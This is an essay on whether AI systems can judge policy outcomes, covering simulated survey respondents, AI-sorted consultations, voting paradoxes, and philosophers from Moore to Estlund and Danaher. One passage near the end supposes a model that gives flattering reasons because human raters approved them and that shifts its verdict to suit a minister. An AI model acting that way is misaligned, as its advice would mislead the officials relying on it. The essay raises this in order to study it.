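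In a larger test with a newer model, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center had Claude Opus 4.6 answer three surveys in place of the people who had taken them (*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026). Across nearly 300 questions, the results differed from the human ones by an average of 12 percentage points. The model put approval of Donald Trump at 46% when it was 34%, and predicted that 3% of adults had heard a lot about data centres when 25% had. The average error was 15 points for Black respondents and 16 for Republicans. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

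Pew ran the model on a low reasoning setting, and stronger models are now available, so these errors may shrink. However, opinions about current events will stay difficult to predict until someone asks real people about them, because a model cannot learn how the public reacted to an event from surveys taken before it.

Companies already sell simulated opinion. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that the news site Axios published a figure for trust in doctors and nurses without at first saying that it came from simulated people. Singapore's government uses simulated people more narrowly. Its tool Echo, described in GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, lets officials test public messages on AI personas to find possible misunderstandings before release.

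### Sorting what people have said

Governments more often use language models to sort the opinions of real people. British officials reviewing the water industry used a tool called Consult to group more than 50,000 responses by theme. According to government figures reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking it.

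The UK's transport department has used a similar tool on responses about its national transport strategy. According to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, an evaluation found that the tool matched responses to themes less accurately for some demographic groups. Staff review the list of themes before the tool assigns responses to them. This review should catch missing themes, but it will not catch responses that the tool then assigns to the wrong theme.

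Canada used four language models to analyse 64,600 responses to a consultation on AI policy, along with 32 reports from experts. For *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) had two chatbots summarise the expert reports and compared the results with the government's account. The experts had criticised slow procurement and warned that grants could shield firms from competition, but the government's account softened such points into a list of balanced priorities. Since Geist's summaries also came from AI, the softening probably came from the instructions given to the government's models or from the editing. Geist could make this comparison only because the government had published the expert reports, and he could not do the same for the public's responses, which it had not published.

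### When majorities go in circles

Even a perfect record of everyone's preferences leaves the problem of how to combine them, for example when three councillors must choose between a clinic, a park and a library.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | Park | Library |
| Ben | Park | Library | Clinic |
| Cat | Library | Clinic | Park |

The clinic beats the park, the park beats the library, and the library beats the clinic, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each councillor ranks the options consistently. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes decides the result.

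The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose we want a rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. We might also ask that:

- if everyone ranks X above Y, the group does too;
- the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two;
- no one person's ranking always decides the group's.

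Arrow showed that no rule can meet all these conditions. The theorem does not apply to willingness-to-pay surveys, because they use amounts of money instead of rankings, but analysts must then decide whether a pound counts equally for everyone. Cycles are also impossible if the options lie along a line, such as levels of spending, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other option.

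Different voting rules can pick different winners even when there is no cycle. Suppose 45 residents rank the clinic first, the park second and the library third. Another 35 prefer the library, then the park, then the clinic, and 20 prefer the park, then the library, then the clinic. The clinic has the most first choices, but the library would beat it by 55 to 45 in a run-off between the two leading options. The park would beat either of them head to head. A programmer who picks one of these rules has made a value judgement about what makes an option the group's choice.

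The Habermas Machine can use the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. When three statements form a cycle, the method in effect ignores the narrowest majority. Suppose statement X beats statement Y by 51 to 49. Adding a statement Z that beats X by 60 to 40 but loses to Y by 70 to 30 changes the winner from X to Y. Because a language model writes the statements, it can affect which one wins without misrepresenting anyone's opinion. Developers could test for this by rerunning the election with different statements and voting rules. If the same statement kept winning, the choice of rule would matter much less.

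### Wanting something and its being good

People may also want things because they lack information. Many parents might support fines for collecting children late from nursery until they learned that fines can make lateness worse. Researchers could use a model to predict what people would want if they knew more, but they couldn't check its predictions against an ordinary survey. They would also have to decide which facts to assume people knew, and a campaigner could get almost any result by choosing those facts carefully.

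Preferences can also adapt to hardship. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta the year after the Bengal famine of 1943. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although there was little reason to think the widows were healthier. A system that inferred medical need from these answers would give the widowers priority. The American health software had a similar flaw because it treated low past spending as a sign of low need. Correcting for adapted preferences is also risky, because officials could ignore what people say by dismissing any complaint or contentment as adapted.

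Even informed and unadapted preferences do not settle what is desirable. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. G. E. Moore replied in 1903 that "desirable" means worth desiring, not able to be desired. Desires can still be evidence of what is desirable, since people usually know a good deal about their own lives, but they can mislead, as when a majority wants something unjust.

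If the patients of the hospital with 1,000 specialist hours voted in their own interests, plan A, which turned away the ten sickest, would win 200 to 10. Learning from votes would then lead to the same plan as maximising years of healthy life. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour majorities in this way, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. Someone would have to decide which minorities need protection and how much, and deciding this by majority vote might again go against the ten patients. But voters often care about others, and a wider public that included the patients' families might well reject plan A.

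### A prediction of consent

A surgeon who is certain that a conscious patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because even an accurate prediction of agreement does not give the surgeon permission. Asking also lets the patient set conditions or refuse for a reason nobody predicted.

Habermolt lets users correct what their agents say, but only 8 of the 91 users with agents on the site had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents said, or may never have checked it. Treating their silence as agreement would make a discussion among agents look like a decision by 91 people.

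Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, accept simulating the public but want the people concerned to help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, and to be able to contest the results. Otherwise, they argue, a political dispute can turn into a technical one that only the modellers are equipped to join. Such participation would be a heavy requirement for a tool like Echo, which only helps officials word a message that citizens can still criticise, but it is much more reasonable when a simulation would replace a consultation.

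### Diluting democracy or widening it

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling Koster's system democratic. They describe it as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy needs much more than a way to find the most popular policy, including leaders who compete for office, organisations that speak for different groups, and discussion in which people change their minds. They warn that if researchers call anything that counts preferences democratic, the public may come to expect less of democracy, and power may pass to the companies that own the data and computers.

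Koster and colleagues had already said that they were offering a research method and did not support "AI government", and that elected representatives would keep control of implementing policies. This answers the charge that they wanted to replace politics, but not the complaint about the label. The criticism applies even more strongly to simulated citizens, who cannot organise or vote anyone out. It applies less to the Habermas Machine, whose participants give reasons, criticise drafts and sometimes change their views.

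Defenders also point out that existing methods reach few people. The Habermas Machine's developers describe how patients, doctors and the public helped rewrite the American formula for allocating donated kidneys. The new formula was fairer and many people praised it, but the process took 20 years. Citizens' assemblies allow careful discussion among only a small number of people, and elections gather very little information from each of millions of voters. Software can reach more people between elections. In Finland, over 18,000 people took part in one online consultation in 2024, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026).

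Some people may avoid public discussions that use AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans, which found that participants were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen what such a system produces, so experience might change their minds.

People can also take part without having influence. *Yea or Nay*, by Liu and Xiao, cites a review of 21 papers on involving the public in AI projects, which found that most of the work only informed or consulted people. A trial in the London borough of Camden, described in Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, shows one way to give residents a larger role. More than 1,200 residents first said what mattered to them in social care. Then 41 of them, randomly selected to reflect the borough, discussed it online. The organisers are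 putting the group's ideas back to the wider borough before the 41 reach their conclusions, so residents can object to what others have proposed in their name.

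## Whether a machine can judge an outcome desirable

G. E. Moore's objection that Mill had confused what people desire with what is worth desiring applied a more general argument about the word "good", which Moore set out in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). The argument bears on policy software because an objective such as "years of healthy life" serves in practice as a definition of a good outcome.

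### Moore's open question

Moore argued that whatever definition of "good" someone proposes, we can still sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good. Suppose "good" means "what we desire to desire". We can still ask whether it is good that we desire to desire a particular outcome. Likewise, asking whether pleasure is good is different from asking whether pleasure is pleasant.

In the invented hospital, plan A produced the most years of healthy life by turning away the ten sickest patients. A manager could say "plan A gives the most years, but it isn't a good outcome" without contradicting herself, even if she is mistaken. If "good outcome" meant "outcome with the most years of healthy life", her statement would be a contradiction, like calling a bachelor married.

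The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) sets out the standard objections to the argument. Each use of it rules out only one definition, so the right one may not have been tested yet. William Frankena objected in 1939 that the argument begs the question, since anyone who thinks "good" means "pleasant" will deny that the question is open. Moore could answer that "pleasure is good" doesn't look like "pleasure is pleasure", but a correct definition can be surprising, because people often use a concept well without being able to define it. Moore's defenders reply that this surprise wears off with reflection, while no amount of reflection makes "pleasure is good" seem like a mere explanation of a word.

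A later objection, influential since the 1970s, is that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Someone who knows no chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some measurable property. Derek Parfit replied that our idea of water has a gap, since water is whatever stuff explains how lakes and rivers behave, and chemistry fills that gap. He thought our idea of goodness has no such gap. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

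Much of Moore's argument holds for policy analysis even if his critics are right. If goodness is a measurable property, someone still has to discover which one, and a programmer does not do that by choosing an objective. But the argument applies as much to people as to machines, since a minister who defends a plan by pointing to its score has also left open whether the plan is good. It therefore shows that judging a policy takes more than a score, but not that only a human could supply the rest.

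Moore defined what we ought to do as whatever produces the most good. Bertrand Russell used Moore's own argument against this definition, pointing out that we can sensibly ask whether we ought to do what produces the most good. Moore accepted the point. So even if a machine could reliably recognise the best outcome, a police force that could prevent the most harm by abandoning fraud victims would still face the question of whether it ought to abandon them.

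### What a machine's verdict would be

Moore, a realist, thought that moral judgements are true or false whatever anyone believes or feels. If he was right, a machine that ranks plan B above plan A could be correct, and machines might one day be correct more often than people. But it would be hard to find out whether they were, because Moore held that we know basic moral truths by direct insight, which can be mistaken, and not by inference from other facts. We could not check the machine's ranking independently, as someone with an early telescope could check its view of a distant inscription by walking over to read the stone.

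We could test the machine only on cases where we already trust our own verdict. Suppose we somehow knew that a machine was right in 95% of yes-or-no cases and a panel of officials in 90%, with independent errors. When they disagreed, the machine would be right with a probability of

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 68%

so the panel should usually defer. But the 95% would have to come from settled cases, the only ones anyone can mark, whereas the panel needs the figure for unsettled ones. Nor would the errors be independent if the machine had learned from human writing. A model trained on the books of 1800 might have passed every test its owners set and shared most of their mistakes about women.

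The panel can avoid some of this problem by asking the machine for reasons. If it identifies a group of patients whom everyone had forgotten, the officials can check that themselves without trusting the machine's moral judgement.

Expressivists deny that there are moral facts to track. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson held that moral judgements express attitudes, and in R. M. Hare's version nobody sincerely accepts that something is good without some motivation to pursue it. On this account, a machine without attitudes could state that an outcome is desirable but could not sincerely judge it so. Predicting other people's attitudes would not help. A model's prediction that 62% of residents approve of a scheme does not contradict a resident who thinks the scheme wrong, and the model could disagree with her only if it had its own attitude towards the scheme.

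Whether any machine has an attitude depends on what counts as one. If motivation is enough, we can observe whether a system's verdicts guide its choices. In tests, some models reversed their verdicts when the question was reworded, and such verdicts would fail even this modest standard. If an attitude must also involve feeling, behaviour may never show whether a machine has one. A machine that did have attitudes would be another participant in the argument about pensions, and expressivism gives no reason to let it decide that argument.

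Constructivists hold that a policy or principle is right if people would agree to it under suitable conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. A machine could apply the same idea to the hospital by supposing that none of the 210 patients knows whether she is one of the ten or one of the 200. Each patient could then expect an average of 0.48 of a year under plan A and 0.33 under plan B. The economist John Harsanyi thought that a rational person in this position would maximise the average, which favours plan A. Rawls thought she would guard against the worst position, which probably favours plan B. The machine's answer therefore depends on what attitude to risk someone has specified for the choosers.

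Even with the right specification, the machine would identify only what people would agree to, not anything they had actually agreed to. Some constructivists accept this because they think hypothetical agreement makes a principle right. Habermas thinks rightness depends on a real discussion among the people affected, which a machine could help with but could not hold for them.

### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

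In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning users' statements into questions. He was startled to see people confide in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers can decide but cannot choose. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computation that someone can program, while choosing comes from judgement, which takes in things that have no numerical form, such as emotions. One objection to such claims, from a University of Southampton course slide, is that it isn't clear whether people can really choose either.

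Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, argued that a computer learns from a different experience of the world, so its intelligence must stay alien to some human affairs. He was replying to a hostile review by McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and had read Weizenbaum's book as assuming that computers are stupid. Weizenbaum answered that he saw no way to set a bound on the intelligence a computer could reach. *The Limits of Computation*, an article about ELIZA, quotes his view that computers serving as judges and psychiatrists might even reach correct decisions, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

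The philosopher James Moor gave the best early reply in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He argued that Weizenbaum had mistaken a lack of information for a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may treat a village's illnesses better than anyone who lives there, and a computer may be very good at choosing antibiotics even though it never has an infection. Moor thought competence had to be found out by testing. The record of right and wrong answers is enough when standards are clear, as in betting on horses, but we have to look harder at the justifications when standards are fuzzy, as in marking essays. His example was MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules that recommended antibiotics and could explain its recommendations. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

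Moor's reply works well for medicine, where nearly everyone wants the patient to recover. But he also held that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or which of them take priority, because there is nothing more basic to judge such decisions by. He thought this would hardly restrict computers, since people rarely change their basic values. That seems wrong for policy analysis, where the restriction would cover much of what a finance ministry does. Setting η, the aversion to inequality, or δ, the preference for having benefits sooner, gives some values priority over others, and governments revise these numbers every few years.

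Angus (1979), a sympathetic reviewer, complained in *Wisdom and Machines* that Weizenbaum described the defects of calculation at length but never said what judgement is. He also pointed out that if thinking has to stay within the context that formed it, nobody could criticise that context. Yet reformers do criticise the customs they grew up with, sometimes with help from foreigners. A machine's distance from human life might occasionally help in the same way.

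Some of the case against machines in the 1970s rested on limits that no longer exist. Angus reports that Weizenbaum thought no program could understand everyday language in general, because so much of it depends on context. Moor himself illustrated the gap with a pun, that Christopher Columbus had a "global recognition" no computer had ever had. Language models can now explain such puns easily. They have also learned from a vast record of human experience, so their training is less alien to human life than Weizenbaum expected. But that experience is second-hand, and no model has lived through what it describes, such as growing old on a small pension.

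Weizenbaum also made a claim about what people ought to do, which faster computers don't refute. He wrote that since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. This claim is weaker than the one about what is "always and necessarily" so, and much easier to defend, because "yet" leaves room for later evidence.

### Reckoning without stakes

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, made a more detailed case in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do "reckoning", which is manipulating representations without any commitment to whether the world matches them. He argued that judgement requires a thinker to care whether it does. In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Scientific American, he wrote that a system with judgement must face real threats, defer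 to reality over its own inputs and, in the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase, "give a damn".

One of Smith's examples is a cup of coffee that seems to leap two inches into the air. He would not believe it. He knows cups don't do that, so he would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk. Another example is a child who lets a catastrophe happen and protests, "But I did everything you said!" We leave adults in charge of children because nobody can list everything that matters.

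The hospital's optimiser behaved just like that child. Language models are harder to fault on these examples. A current model told about the leaping cup will suggest the blink and the jostled desk, and models routinely fill in what an instruction leaves out. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute written the year after his death, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell grants that reckoning has reached gold-medal level in mathematics competitions. She still thinks Smith was right about judgement. In her view, chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake. Smith's argument about coping with context has therefore lost much of its force, but his argument about stakes still stands because none of the abilities models have learned was meant to address it.

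It is less clear why judgement should need stakes. We don't want a judge to hear a case involving a company she owns shares in, and a board member whose mother is one of the ten patients should not vote on plan A. Smith himself described judgement as dispassionate. Giving a machine something to lose would more likely give it interests of its own than concern for the patients. Caring about the truth is a more plausible requirement, but we recognise it in other people mostly by their conduct, such as checking facts, admitting mistakes and holding a view under pressure. Researchers can test machines for all of these. Someone who passed every such test without caring about the truth would pose a philosophical problem, but might not be a worse adviser.

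The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk has a more practical objection. Smith thought that without genuine intelligence, a system is fit for use only when people will take responsibility for every step and every piece of data. Pamuk replies that his standard is an ideal that people often fail to meet too. To know whether a human should make a decision, we need to know how often humans judge well in such cases, and what happens when they don't. She also notes that people tend to narrow their definition of intelligence as machines improve. For example, people admired feats of mental arithmetic as genius until machines could do them. A utilitarian, for whom acting rightly means solving a maximisation problem, wouldn't accept that judging differs from reckoning.

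Pamuk does not dispute Smith's distinction, but she denies that it tells us where to use AI. She is surely right about this, since a system might lack judgement entirely and still kill fewer patients than a tired doctor. But comparing errors requires a way of counting them, as she half concedes when she wonders whether her own weighing of costs and benefits is the kind of calculating Smith feared. We can count patients who die of infections, but the hospital's managers and their critics disagree about whether plan A would be an error at all.

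Smith gave no test for telling which tasks need judgement. Pamuk, drawing on the work of the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, suggests that political decisions need it and technical ones do not. This test still requires a way to tell political decisions from technical ones. Choosing a discount rate, for example, looks technical, but it determines how much weight an analysis gives to people alive in 2075.

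### Judgement that nobody can write down

Aristotle observed that laws are general and so go wrong in cases lawmakers did not foresee. He compared good judgement to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argued that no set of rules could capture what a decent person knows about how to act. However carefully we wrote the rules, following them mechanically would sometimes strike us as wrong.

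If computers can only follow rules, this seems to rule out a machine judging whether an outcome is desirable. *The 2023 Elson Ethics Lecture* (St George's House, 2023) defines algorithms as wholly determinate procedures and argues that applying such methods to ethics strips it of substance. The argument does count against a program that contains a list of moral rules, and it explains why the police force's plan could meet every written constraint and still neglect the victims of complicated fraud.

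Language models do not work from a list of moral rules. Each step of a model's computation is determinate arithmetic, but none of those steps is a rule about when to break a promise. Moor made the general point in 1979 that what seems lawless at one level may be perfectly lawful at another. A nurse's neurons may also obey exact physical laws, but we do not infer from this that the nurse is applying a moral code. Some developers use written principles in training, but these are in ordinary language, and a model has to interpret them as an official interprets a statute.

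McDowell had a deeper point, which this reply does not answer so easily. He thought that the cases we call cruel, for example, may have nothing in common that someone could recognise without sharing our concerns. An outsider could memorise a thousand examples and still not know whether the next case was cruel. This implies that a system with no concern for anyone will misjudge new cases. Models' success at identifying the morally relevant features of unfamiliar dilemmas counts against the strong version of this prediction. Their occasional failures are compatible with it, but they could also come from an ordinary lack of skill, since human beginners fail too.

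A learned standard avoids the objection but is harder to scrutinise. Officials can read a list of rules and dispute it line by line, which is why Nesta's developers replaced a model's star ratings with fixed scoring rules. A learned standard bends to fit each case, like the lead ruler, and nobody can predict how far it will bend.

### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. In her view, such options are "on a par" and cannot be placed on one scale. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) uses Chang's theory to argue that there are some choices AI cannot and should not resolve.

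In Chang's main argument, someone tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. If they were equally tasty, a small improvement to the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet. But when whipped cream is added, the taster finds the pie better than it was and still no better than the sorbet, so the two were not equal. No single score U can reproduce these judgements. If neither dessert scores higher, then U(pie) = U(sorbet), and if the cream raises the pie's score, the pie with cream must score higher than the sorbet.

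Sceptics say that the chooser doesn't know which option is better. Chang replies that she has tried both and is the authority on what tastes good to her. This reply is less persuasive for policy, because a council that cannot choose between restoring a theatre and opening a youth clinic usually lacks a great deal of information, including what either would do for the town. John Broome offers another explanation, that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, and that hard choices are borderline cases. Either ignorance or vagueness could explain the council's difficulty without a fourth relation.

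Even if Chang is right, a program can compare such options under a range of weightings and call one better only if it scores higher under all of them. This answers Goodman, who concludes that AI cannot handle such choices because machine learning needs an objective that reduces everything to one number. In an invented example, the theatre scores 8 for culture and 2 for health, the clinic scores 2 and 8, and the council thinks culture should count for between 40% and 60% of the total. The theatre scores higher at 60% and the clinic at 40%, so the program calls neither better. This remains true if a better stage raises the theatre's culture score to 8.5.

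| Option | Total if culture counts for 40% | Total if culture counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Theatre with a better stage | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Youth clinic | 5.6 | 4.4 |

The better stage improves the theatre at every weight, but neither version of the theatre beats the clinic at every weight, and the clinic doesn't beat either version at every weight. The pie and the sorbet follow the same pattern. The program can report that it can't rank the clinic against either version of the theatre, but it can't determine whether the options are on a par, impossible to compare or hard to know about.

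Parity causes more trouble for systems that learn values by watching people choose. If the council picks the theatre over the clinic, such a system may infer that the council thinks the theatre is at least as good. That inference is false if the two are on a par. Goodman adds evidence from psychology that people often form preferences while choosing, so asking them to pick between two options can produce the opposite ranking from asking them to price each. The system may therefore have no preference to predict before the choice is made.

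For Chang, people facing a hard choice can still commit to an option. If the council commits to the theatre, it makes the town one that values its stage, and this gives the council a reason it did not have before. The alternative is to drift, which means choosing an option without committing to it. Chang proposes designing AI so that machines bring people into the process when they reach a hard choice.

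Goodman applies this to fairness, arguing that rival definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one. The first claim is too quick, because when two definitions conflict, as they did with COMPAS, one may still be better for a particular purpose. Whether a high-risk rating leads to prison or to help seems a good reason to prefer one. The second claim is stronger where the options really are on a par. A machine could pick the theatre and stick to it for decades, but the town's residents would not have chosen it.

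Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, goes further and rejects the "optimizing mindset", which he thinks has led the ethics of AI to focus on satisfying preferences. A person can accept that there are many values without accepting parity, since they may value both culture and health and still be sure that this town needs the clinic.

### The right reasons

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published an argument about autonomous weapons that would apply even to machines that always judged correctly. They imagined a racist who wants to kill members of an ethnic group and enlists when his country fights a just war against them. He obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets, but most people would still think it better to send a soldier who fights for the just cause. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concluded that it matters whether someone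 does the right thing for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot do this because it does not act for reasons at all. In their view, it has no beliefs or desires and cannot treat one fact as counting in favour of another. They allowed that a large enough advantage in performance could outweigh this.

Functionalists reply that a belief or a desire is any state that plays a certain part in producing behaviour. Suppose a system ranks plan B first, and its ranking changes if we make the ten patients less ill but not if we change only their postcodes. Suppose it also applies the same concern to hospitals that are new to it, and acts on that concern even when doing so hinders its other goals. On this view, the patients' illness is the system's reason for its ranking, in the only sense in which anyone has reasons. Moor noted that people make many decisions without being aware of them, for instance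 while driving in heavy traffic, so awareness cannot be essential to deciding.

The reply depends on the system passing such tests, and language models raise a particular doubt. Like a flattering official, a model might mention the patients' illness only because human raters approved of such answers during its training. If so, its verdict should shift when it is told that the minister prefers plan A. A model whose verdict stayed the same across many such trials would meet the functionalists' standard, but no test of behaviour could satisfy those who think that reasons require experience.

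Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, doubts that the ability to respond to reasons would be enough. In "Why machines cannot be moral" (2021), he argues that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. Advice about forgiveness carries more weight from someone who has had something to forgive. This is plausible for advice between friends but much less so for public policy, where officials are supposed to reach decisions that would be equally sound from anyone in the post. We don't ask about an economist's life when judging their estimate of a wetland's value. But when a health board tells families why their relatives will go untreated, it may matter to the families that the people speaking could one day be patients themselves.

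The soldier in the example also acts, whereas an adviser only recommends. If a model produces an argument for plan B, and the board weighs it and adopts the plan because the sickest patients have a claim to care, then the board has acted for the right reason, whatever happened inside the model. If the board adopts the plan without reading it, the ten patients receive the same treatment, but Purves and his colleagues would say that nobody gave it to them for their sake.

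## Who is entitled to judge

Many writers think people should judge policy outcomes even if a machine could do so as well as any minister, judge or hospital board. Most of their reasons would still hold if nobody could find fault with the machine's verdicts.

### "Do not automate value judgements"

Nyrup, Whittlestone and Cave proposed this guideline to Britain's Committee on Standards in Public Life. Their argument starts from the fact that reasonable people make different value judgements. A society has to act anyway, so it needs institutions such as elections, consultations and courts to settle which judgements it will act on, in a way that even the losing side can accept. Officials belong to these institutions or carry out their decisions, so they have a duty to make sure that public services follow judgements the institutions have approved. Officials can't do this, or answer for the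 results, if they don't know which judgements a system relies on.

The slogan is stricter than the guideline. Nyrup and colleagues oppose letting AI make, or substantially contribute to, decisions without human oversight when those decisions rest on potentially controversial value judgements. They want officials to make those judgements explicit and, as far as possible, to have the relevant decision-makers validate them. A ministry could still let a program rank railway schemes using an inequality aversion (η) of 1.3, because the Treasury chose and published that figure. The managers of the invented hospital could ask a language model what is wrong with plan A, which turned away the ten sickest patients, as long as they judged its objections themselves.

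The argument supports having somebody with authority approve the value judgements behind a decision, but it is less clear that a person has to make each one. Parliament could pass a law letting a machine set hospital priorities for five years, which would give the machine the same kind of backing as a regulator. Nyrup and colleagues might reply that Parliament would be approving a judge without knowing its judgements, but Parliament does that whenever it sets up an independent agency. To rule out the machine, they would need to explain why delegating power to it is worse than delegating power to a committee.

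The term "potentially controversial" is also very broad. It would cover the penalty for errors in a flood forecast, and officials who had to validate every such choice would have little time for anything else. They could use switching values to find the few choices that affect the decision.

### Explaining a decision by its values

To meet Nyrup and colleagues' demand for value explainability, officials would have to state what goals a system pursues, what limits it respects, and what trade-offs it makes, including how well it works for different groups. A patient turned away under plan A could then learn that the hospital was maximising years of healthy life, that it had set no minimum for the seriously ill, and that treating all ten would have meant 30 fewer years of healthy life overall. She could dispute each of these points before the board. A list of the entries in her medical record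 that lowered her priority would be much less useful in that dispute, but she would need it to discover that the hospital had mixed her up with someone else.

A judgement about a policy outcome is easiest to explain when someone has written down the values separately from the forecasts. If a language model weighs each case afresh, there is no list of trade-offs to publish. The reasons it gives may not be what produced its judgement, though people also invent reasons afterwards. An agency can avoid this problem by treating the model's judgement as advice and publishing the reasons its own staff acted on.

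### Experts and bosses

A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, uses this example to separate expertise from authority. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference that people should rule because they know best the "expert/boss fallacy."

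Most people have never consented to their government's authority, so that authority needs another basis. The philosopher Estlund proposes that a justification for coercing people must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, such as the view that one's own race should rule the others, but many mistaken views do. Under this requirement, a government could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, even if the Pope knew God's will.

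Estlund argues that democracy needs more than fairness to be legitimate, because tossing a coin would be just as fair and much cheaper. He compares democracy to a jury. Within limits, a jury's verdict binds both the jailer and the would-be vigilante even when it is wrong, partly because trials recognisably tend to get the answer right. He thinks democracy also does better than chance, and better than any other generally acceptable procedure. A more accurate procedure may exist, but he doesn't think its accuracy would give it authority.

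An excellent machine judge might be such a procedure, but a reasonable citizen could doubt that it is excellent, because its record covers only moral questions that people have already settled.

In 2006, Estlund and the economist Bryan Caplan debated experts' authority in the online magazine *Cato Unbound*. Caplan argued that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of economists would. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* and allowed that some bosses are legitimate, but he denied that knowing best is enough to make them so. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is still a better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test of acceptability was close to circular.

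Caplan has a point about the test, because Estlund leaves the list of disqualified views open, and a defender of democracy could keep adding her opponents' views to it. But the case for democracy requires only the modest claim that discussion and voting do better than a coin toss, which most people can accept. To accept the machine as their ruler, they would have to agree that it judges better than they do on questions they care about deeply. If nearly everyone agreed on this for some kind of decision, Estlund's argument would no longer count against giving the machine authority over it.

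### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher extends Estlund's worry to computers. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part. He takes from Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) the point that rule by those who know best need not mean a permanent elite. A group or a machine might have the advantage only for a few decisions and a short time. A series of individually sensible delegations could therefore gradually erode legitimacy.

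Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both. He describes an Amazon warehouse where software stores each item wherever there is room, so very different products end up side by side. This saves space, and the staff understand its purpose, but they can't find anything without the software.

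He thinks citizens are entitled to more understanding than that. Someone whom a tax algorithm picks for an audit should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, even if she never sees the details of the code. This is hard to arrange because companies and governments keep their systems secret, the engineers who train them can't always understand the rules they learn, and each program interacts with many others.

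Danaher doesn't want governments to abandon algorithms, which can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss. They might also be fairer. He discusses Tal Zarsky's argument that limiting officials' discretion protects minorities from unconscious bias, though he notes that programmers can build the same bias into software. He doubts that human review would solve the problem. Even if a system is simple enough for people to review, only experts will be able to do it, and everyone else will have to trust them. Citizens would then be ruled by experts instead of algorithms. Giving everyone a personal AI assistant might only increase their deference. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, being a top player could be a handicap, because top players overruled the computer too often.

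Danaher's standard is demanding, since few citizens could explain how their government approves medicines. He replies that this is a compromise we should escape if we can, and that algorithms may make it worse. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues more narrowly that opacity undermines legitimacy only by causing violations of people's rights and of obligations to them. This view fits ordinary cases better. Hardly anyone minds not knowing how a computer times the traffic lights. But a woman who loses her disability benefit has a right to appeal, and she can't make much use of it if nobody can tell her why she lost the money.

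### Someone to answer for the decision

MPs can question a minister, voters can remove her, and in extreme cases a court can punish her. An agency can also question a language model and switch it off. The prospect of losing an election might make a minister more careful about how a policy affects pensioners, but there is little reason to think that the prospect of being switched off makes a model more careful.

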